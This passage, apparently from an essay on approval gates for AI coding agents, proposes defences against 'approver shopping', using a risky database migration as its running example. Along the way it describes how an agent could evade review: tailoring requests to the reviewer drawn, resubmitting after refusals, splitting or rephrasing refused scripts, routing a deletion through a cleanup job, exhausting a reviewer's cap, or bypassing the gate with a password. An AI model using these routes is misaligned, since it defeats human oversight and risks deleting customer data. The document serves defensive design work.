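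A cap also limits the influence of reviewers who want to refuse. Some academics try to get assigned to papers they dislike so that they can reject them. Similarly, a database owner who opposes every change could block a project if every request went to that person.

Exceptions can undo much of the benefit of random assignment, as the exception for related cases did in Waco. Random assignment also gives little protection if the requester can withdraw a request and resubmit it for a new assignment, which the next section covers.

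### Hiding who was drawn

An agent that sees which reviewer was drawn can still tailor its request to that person. It might tell the project manager that Friday's release depends on the migration, or tell the database owner that a full backup exists. Both statements may be true, but neither mentions the billing system. Williams and colleagues' model similarly learned to tailor its advice to its users.

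The company can prevent approver shopping by hiding the reviewer's identity until the decision. The agent then has to write one request for whoever might read it, which gives it a reason to include the facts the strictest reviewer would want.

If the reviewer is anonymous, the developer can't walk over to the database owner and explain the problem, and the two can't easily work out a safer version of the request together. The system could pass questions and answers between them without names, but that is slower, and it works badly for questions like "Do you remember what we decided in March?" A reviewer nobody can identify may also be less careful. The company can reduce that problem by recording the reviewer's name and revealing it after the decision, or at least showing it to whoever checks the reviewers' work.

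Anonymity is also fragile. In a pool of three, a requester who guesses at random will identify the reviewer a third of the time, and the content of a refusal can narrow the guess, since one that discusses table locks probably didn't come from the project manager. Anonymity can fail in large pools too. ICLR (2025) reported that a fault in OpenReview had exposed the names of anonymous authors and reviewers. Before OpenReview fixed it, people had collected the details of more than ten thousand papers, 45% of the conference's total, and ICLR learned almost immediately of possible attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. Adding randomness to the assignment helps a little. Without it, anyone can work out who reviewed which paper if the conference publishes its fit scores and assignment method.

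### When the requester should have a say

Requesters often have information that a routing rule lacks. The developer may have learned last week that someone in finance built the connection between billing and the customer table, while the ownership file still lists a person who has changed jobs. Saveski and colleagues note that automated matching at conferences draws many complaints, from both authors and reviewers, about reviewers who lack expertise. A colleague who helped plan the migration may also need only five minutes to review it where a stranger would need an hour, but may be less likely to question the plan.

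In an emergency at night, waiting until a random draw picks someone who is awake could do more damage than the migration. NIST's guidance on two-person approval warns of this risk when safety depends on an immediate response. A company can allow for emergencies and still keep the rule. For example, the on-call engineer could approve moving the old rows to an archive, which the company can undo, and leave the database owner to decide on the permanent deletion in the morning.

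For ordinary requests, the requester can suggest a reviewer without choosing one. The developer could nominate the person in finance, and the system could add that person as an adviser while the database owner still decides. Alternatively, the developer could choose, but only among reviewers who meet a standard set by the company.

In the migration example, if only the database owner and the on-call engineer meet that standard, the probability of approving a dangerous migration falls from 50% to 20%, even when the developer picks the more lenient of the two. Choosing between them at random lowers it to 15%, and always sending the request to the database owner lowers it to 10%. A company unwilling to take the choice away entirely would therefore gain more from removing the project manager from the list than from choosing at random among the remaining reviewers.

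## How can a change of reviewer be made to gain nothing?

Random assignment does little if a requester can get a new draw after every refusal. Suppose the agent has manipulated the fit scores so that, even with a cap of 0.5, each draw has a 50% chance of reaching the project manager. Over three draws, the chance of reaching the project manager at least once is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all decisions are independent, the chance that someone approves a dangerous migration rises from 30% with one draw to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, with three. That is higher than the 50% chance if the developer could pick the project manager outright.

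Once one reviewer has refused a request, the others must respect the refusal unless something relevant has changed. The requester then gains nothing simply by trying another reviewer. Withdrawals need a similar rule. If the developer sees that the database owner is reviewing the migration and withdraws the request, any resubmission should go back to the owner.

### Recognising the same request

Software can easily spot a script identical to a refused one, but changing a single character defeats that check. An approval should cover only the exact script that the reviewer saw, as in Jing's system, but a refusal has to cover any script that would have the same effect. The company could record what the refused migration would have done, for example "permanently delete these 40,000 rows from the production customer table". A new script would then match if it deleted those rows, even if it was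 written in another programming language or the agent described it as "archiving inactive accounts".

The agent's description is a poor basis for this comparison. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests designs in which a trusted card describes the action to the approver. One approver in the tests bases its decision on the agent's text whenever it can see any. The card protected this approver only when the design removed or hid the agent's explanation.

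The gate can catch a refused request that comes back in parts by checking for overlap, so that any script that would delete even one of the 40,000 rows counts as part of that request. This still misses steps with different effects. The agent might mark the accounts as closed, which nobody has refused, and a nightly cleanup job might then delete every closed account. A reviewer is more likely to notice this with a log of the agent's earlier steps, which helped people catch unsafe requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

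A change is relevant if it answers the reason for the refusal. If the owner refused because the billing system reads some of the rows, the developer could leave those rows out or show that billing no longer needs them. A backup, a new description, a closer deadline or a different engineer on call wouldn't answer that objection. So a refusal should bind only if the reviewer gave a reason. If the reviewer says "I don't have time to look at this", the request should go to another qualified reviewer, because the first one hasn't made a decision about the migration.

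US courts have a similar rule for lawsuits, called claim preclusion. Once a court has made a final decision on the merits of a claim, the same parties can't litigate it again before another judge. Federal courts generally define a claim by the events behind it, so a plaintiff can't get a second try by changing the legal theory or suing over one part of a dispute at a time. A dismissal for lack of jurisdiction doesn't count, because the court never considered the merits. The loser can appeal, and can sometimes have the judgment reopened within a year by producing evidence that reasonable effort would not have uncovered earlier.

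The rule has a gap that an approval gate should avoid. A federal plaintiff can usually drop a case once, before the defendant has responded, and then file it again, perhaps in front of a different judge. Refusals at a gate should also arguably be less final than court judgments, because a court hears both sides at length before it decides, while a reviewer may have spent 16 seconds on a prompt.

### Who may overturn a refusal?

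Some refusals are wrong, so requesters need a way to challenge them that isn't just another chance at a lenient reviewer. One option is to let a second reviewer overturn a refusal only with evidence that someone can check.

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested this kind of rule on two small language models. One agent had seven options and was instructed to choose the best one that met a fixed constraint. A reviewing model could then recommend a different option. Under "broad override", the recommendation always took effect, while under the "evidence gate" it took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original choice broke the constraint and the replacement didn't.

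In one set of tasks, each reviewing model replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones under broad override. The evidence gate prevented all of these mistakes, as its design guarantees, but it also blocked useful changes. In another set of tasks, where the original choice was acceptable but not the best, broad override found the best option more often, by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other. Ali then gave the reviewers an explicit choice to keep the original decision, replace it or escalate. One model kept all 48 correct decisions, the other replaced all 48, and neither escalated.

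These reviewers were replacing an agent's choice, not overturning a refusal, and larger models might do better. But the results suggest that a second opinion can easily undo a correct first one. An evidence rule suits objections about facts. If the owner says that billing reads the rows, a query log covering the last three months could show that it doesn't. The rule doesn't suit judgements such as "this is too risky so close to the end of the quarter". Ali suggests sending such cases to a vote, a person or a more expensive process, but didn't test this.

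An appeal on a matter of judgement should go to a reviewer whose catch rate is at least as high as the first reviewer's. A higher refusal rate isn't enough, because the extra refusals might be of harmless requests. Even an appeal to a strict reviewer adds some risk. Suppose the owner approves 10% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, and appeals go to an equally good reviewer who decides independently. If every refused requester appeals once, wrong refusals fall from 10% to 1%, but approvals of dangerous requests rise from 10% to 19%. If appeals went to the project manager instead, approvals of dangerous requests would rise to 55%.

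Out of 1,000 requests, 30 of them dangerous, the stricter kind of appeal would approve about 87 safe requests that had been wrongly refused, and about 3 more dangerous ones. That is worthwhile only if approving a dangerous request does less harm than about 32 wrong refusals. Wrongly approving the deletion of customer records may do more harm than that, so the company might allow appeals for reversible actions and require evidence for permanent ones. In either case, it should allow only one appeal.

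### What companies must disclose when they change auditors

A weaker rule lets the requester go to someone new but ensures that the new reviewer, or the public, learns about the earlier objection. The US applies this rule to listed companies that change auditors. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Financial Reporting Manual*, a company must report the change within four business days and state whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed. It must also report any unfavourable or modified opinion from the last two financial years, and any serious disagreement with the auditor in that time, even one resolved to the auditor's satisfaction.

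The company also asks the old auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and files the letter publicly. If the auditor refuses, the company has to disclose that too. The old auditor's version matters because a company hiding a disagreement has no reason to describe it accurately.

Companies that change auditors to get a better opinion are "opinion shopping". Early US studies concluded that this was futile, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than the old auditors' last ones. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that the new auditor's opinion should instead be compared with the one the old auditor would have given if the company had stayed. Suppose a fifth of switching companies got a bad opinion before the switch and a fifth got one after it. If the companies' finances were getting worse,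 the old auditors might have given a third of them a bad opinion, and switching would then have helped a good deal.

Nobody can observe the opinion a company would have got from the auditor it left, so Lennox estimated it with a statistical model, using data on UK companies that switched auditors and others that stayed. The estimated advantage of switching strongly predicted which companies switched.

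Disclosure rules did not make opinion shopping pointless in the US, even though they were stricter than in the UK, where companies did not have to notify the stock exchange of a change of auditor. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the same method to US companies and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than other dismissals, perhaps because the companies waited to see what the old auditor would decide or wanted the new one to have less time to find problems. The estimate depends on the model's predictions, and the share might have been higher without disclosure.

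Companies also have audit committees, groups of directors who are supposed to oversee the choice of auditor. Lennox found that these committees were more likely to disapprove of dismissing an auditor when the motive was opinion shopping. Independent members of committees that disapproved were then more likely to leave, either because management pushed them out or because they didn't want to be associated with the decision. At a software company, a database owner who keeps refusing the project manager's favourite projects could face similar pressure. A binding refusal won't help if the company replaces the person who issued it.

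More recent studies also find that opinion shopping can work. The American Accounting Association describes a study of financially distressed US firms in which most had shopped for audit opinions, which benefited their managers and harmed investors. In Spain, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found that companies got better opinions by changing audit firms but not by changing partners within a firm, although an earlier study in China had found that changing partners worked.

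A change of auditor can also have a good motive. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that moved to another office of the same audit firm. These companies got more favourable opinions about their ability to stay in business, but the researchers attribute most of the moves to a search for better information, often from larger offices with relevant expertise. A disclosure rule still permits such changes.

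### Ethics boards and the rule the FDA dropped

Medical researchers in the US need approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board, before they test a drug or device on people. In 1998 government inspectors reported hearing of "a few situations" in which researchers unhappy with one board had gone to another without telling it about the first. The inspectors worried that the second board might not know about the first board's concerns. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered requiring researchers to disclose earlier reviews, but stressed that the inspectors had never objected to seeking a second opinion.

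The FDA was unsure what researchers should have to disclose. A rule covering only refusals might imply that refusals are more often correct than approvals. If researchers also had to disclose the reasons for approvals, boards would have to start writing those reasons down. The FDA also didn't know how it would catch a researcher who didn't disclose. US auditing addressed that problem because, according to Lennox, the outgoing auditor notified the SEC separately.

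The FDA withdrew the idea four years later, in *Institutional Review Boards* (2006). Most of the 55 commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping and didn't think it was a significant problem. Many worried that sharing decisions among boards, especially for studies at several sites, would add work and delay without protecting anyone. The government office overseeing research on people also had no reason to believe that shopping was common. The FDA concluded that shopping either didn't happen or wasn't serious enough to justify a rule.

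This is weak evidence that shopping was rare, because a board that doesn't know about an earlier refusal can't report a case of shopping. Three years after the withdrawal, an undercover test showed that shopping could work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes the test in *Human Subjects Research* (2009). Its investigators invented a medical device and sent the same research plan to three real boards. One board approved it unanimously and thought the device "probably very safe". Another rejected it unanimously, and one of its members called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third raised so many questions that the investigators gave up. The investigators also set up a fake board that advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it a study to review.

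Three boards are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and the test doesn't show how many real researchers shopped for a board. But anyone willing to try all three could have started testing the device on people.

Most of the FDA's practical difficulties would be smaller inside one company. An approval gate can automatically log each refusal and its reason, so the next reviewer can see them without relying on the requester's honesty or waiting for another institution. The gate has to sit in front of the database, though. If each coding tool keeps its own log, the developer can take a migration refused in one tool to another that has no record of the refusal.

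### Does knowing about a refusal bias the next reviewer?

The FDA worried that a board might follow another's badly reasoned decision, or reject a good study just to be safe. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested whether knowing about an earlier rejection biases academic peer reviewers. In the experiment, 133 novice reviewers, mostly master's and junior PhD students, each reviewed one of 19 machine-learning papers. A random half learned beforehand that their paper had been rejected at a similar conference, and they gave scores averaging 0.78 points lower than the other half's on a ten-point scale. The true effect could plausibly be between 0.24 and 1.30 points, and experienced reviewers might react differently.

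A lower score isn't always a mistake. In the experiment, chance decided which reviewers heard about a rejection, so the news gave no information about the paper's quality. A real refusal usually does give information. If 3% of requests are dangerous, and the owner refuses 90% of those and 10% of safe ones, then 22% of refused requests are dangerous. The next reviewer should therefore be much more suspicious than usual, but shouldn't simply copy the refusal, since the other 78% are safe.

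Stelmakh and colleagues suggest hiding a paper's history until reviewers have formed their own opinion. A machine-learning conference did something similar in 2017 by showing earlier reviews to senior committee members only after the initial reviews were in. Reviewers may still defer to others' opinions afterwards. In a study that Stelmakh and colleagues describe, medical faculty scored grant applications and then saw made-up scores from other reviewers, and 47% changed their own score, nearly always towards the made-up ones. Recording the first opinion at least lets the company see whether a reviewer changed their mind because of a new fact or only because a colleague disagreed.

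At an approval gate, the system could also tell the next reviewer the fact behind a refusal but withhold the refusal itself until they have decided. The reviewer would read that billing uses some of the rows, which they need to know anyway, but not that the owner had said no.

### Requiring several approvals

If every reviewer on a list has to approve, the requester gains nothing by finding the lenient one. But safe requests are wrongly refused more often, and waits are longer. Suppose three reviewers act independently. If each wrongly refuses 5% of safe requests, about 14% of safe requests fail. If each answers within an hour 80% of the time, all three do so about half the time.

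Giving one reviewer better information may help more than adding a second reviewer. If two people with the conventional prompt from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* decided independently and both had to approve, they would approve about 30% of unsafe requests and 84% of legitimate ones. One person with the best display did better on both counts, approving 24.2% and 85.8%, with half as much reviewing. Real pairs would probably do worse than this calculation suggests, because they share mistakes.

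The three ethics boards also missed the same problem. Two saw that the device was dangerous, but none questioned the researcher's forged CV and medical licence. A fake researcher with a safer-looking device might have passed all three. A company that wants a second approval should therefore pick someone whose knowledge differs from the first reviewer's. For the migration, a person from the billing team would add more than another database engineer.

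### Measuring reviewers

Several of these rules require the company to know its reviewers' catch rates. Raw approval rates may not show even which reviewers are lenient, because reviewers see different requests. A database owner who gets every risky script may refuse a fifth of them, while a project manager who mostly sees changes to button labels refuses almost none. This difference doesn't show that the database owner is stricter.

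Comparing reviewers only on randomly assigned requests solves that problem, but slowly. Suppose 3% of requests are dangerous, and one reviewer catches 90% of those while another catches 50%. If neither refuses any safe requests, they approve 97.3% and 98.5% of all requests. The company would need roughly 2,200 requests per reviewer for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Testing reviewers with planted requests is much faster. The company inserts harmless requests that look dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and counts how many the reviewer refuses. The table shows how often reviewers with different catch rates would pass a test with ten planted requests.

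| Catch rate | Refuses at least 5 of 10 | Refuses at least 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 0.6% | almost never |
| 50% | 62% | 5% |
| 89% (Anthropic's AI reviewer) | 99.97% | 91% |

A pass mark of five distinguishes the average tester from the AI reviewer very well, but a reviewer who misses half of all dangerous requests would usually pass. A mark of eight fails most such reviewers, but also about one good reviewer in eleven. The first row assumes that all testers were equally likely to notice a danger. If only a seventh of them ever noticed one, about a seventh would pass, and the test would be a good way to find those testers.

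Planted requests have to be rare, or reviewers will look for them and do better on the test than in ordinary work. If one request in 100 is planted and a reviewer gets 20 requests a day, testing that reviewer ten times takes about 50 working days. Planted requests also have to resemble the real danger, because someone who refuses an obvious command to wipe a server might still miss a migration that breaks billing.

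A reviewer who refuses everything gets a perfect score on this test. If only missed dangers count against reviewers, some will start refusing whenever they have any doubt. The company should also plant ten clearly safe requests and allow at most two refusals among them. With the lower pass mark for the dangerous requests, a reviewer who refuses half of all requests at random would pass both parts only about 3% of the time.

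Reviewers' catch rates should go to whoever maintains the routing rules, not to requesters, who could use them to choose the reviewer most likely to miss a problem.

### Limiting the workload

Even a reviewer who has passed the test can become careless after many prompts, as Anthropic's testers did. A company can limit how many requests one person reviews in a day, although nobody yet knows what the limit should be.

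A daily limit on how many requests each reviewer handles can make approver shopping easier. If migrations go to a less qualified deputy once the owner has done 30 reviews, an agent can send 30 harmless requests in the morning and have the deputy review its migration in the afternoon. Requests over the limit should wait or go to someone who meets the same standard as the owner. The company can also cap how many requests each developer's agents may send, so that one busy agent doesn't use up the owner's limit.

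### The migration, step by step

Suppose the company has adopted these rules, and the agent tries to run its migration at ten on Monday morning (the times here are invented but plausible). The gate first runs the script on a copy of the database, which takes 20 minutes and shows that the script would permanently delete 40,000 customer rows. The copy isn't connected to the billing system, so the test run doesn't reveal the problem. The gate also finds no earlier refusal that covers any of the rows.

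The script deletes rows permanently, so the routing rule sends the request to the database owner and to someone on the billing team. Neither the developer nor the agent can send it to the project manager instead. The owner is in meetings and doesn't answer until one o'clock, when they refuse the request and write that billing reads about 3,000 of the rows. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its results favour its AI reviewer.

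To finish its task, the agent rewrites the script to delete 900 rows at a time. The gate finds that the new script would delete some of the same rows and returns the owner's reason without asking anyone. If the agent had instead marked the accounts as closed and left the deletion to the nightly cleanup job, the gate would probably have missed it. To prevent that, the company would have to put the cleanup job behind the same gate.

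The agent then rewrites the script to leave out the 3,000 rows and archive the others for 90 days before deleting them. This answers the objection, so it counts as a relevant change and goes back to the owner, who already understands the problem and approves it in ten minutes. The person from billing doesn't approve it until Tuesday morning. The agent can use the two approvals only once, and only for this exact script. The whole process has taken a day, whereas the project manager would have approved the original script in minutes.

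If the developer thinks the owner is wrong about billing, they can submit a query log as evidence or appeal once. The appeal may be the weakest part of the design, because a small company might have nobody else with a catch rate as high as the owner's. It would then have to pay an outside expert, accept an appeal reviewer with a lower catch rate, or let the refusal stand.

With the probabilities used above, the owner or an equally strict appeal reviewer approves a dangerous migration 19% of the time. If the person from billing would independently approve one in five dangerous migrations, the chance that one runs is about 4%, compared with 64% if the developer could ask all three original reviewers in turn. If the person from billing misses everything the others miss, the chance stays at 19%. If the agent has a database password that bypasses the gate, it can run the original script on Monday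 morning without any of these reviewers seeing it.
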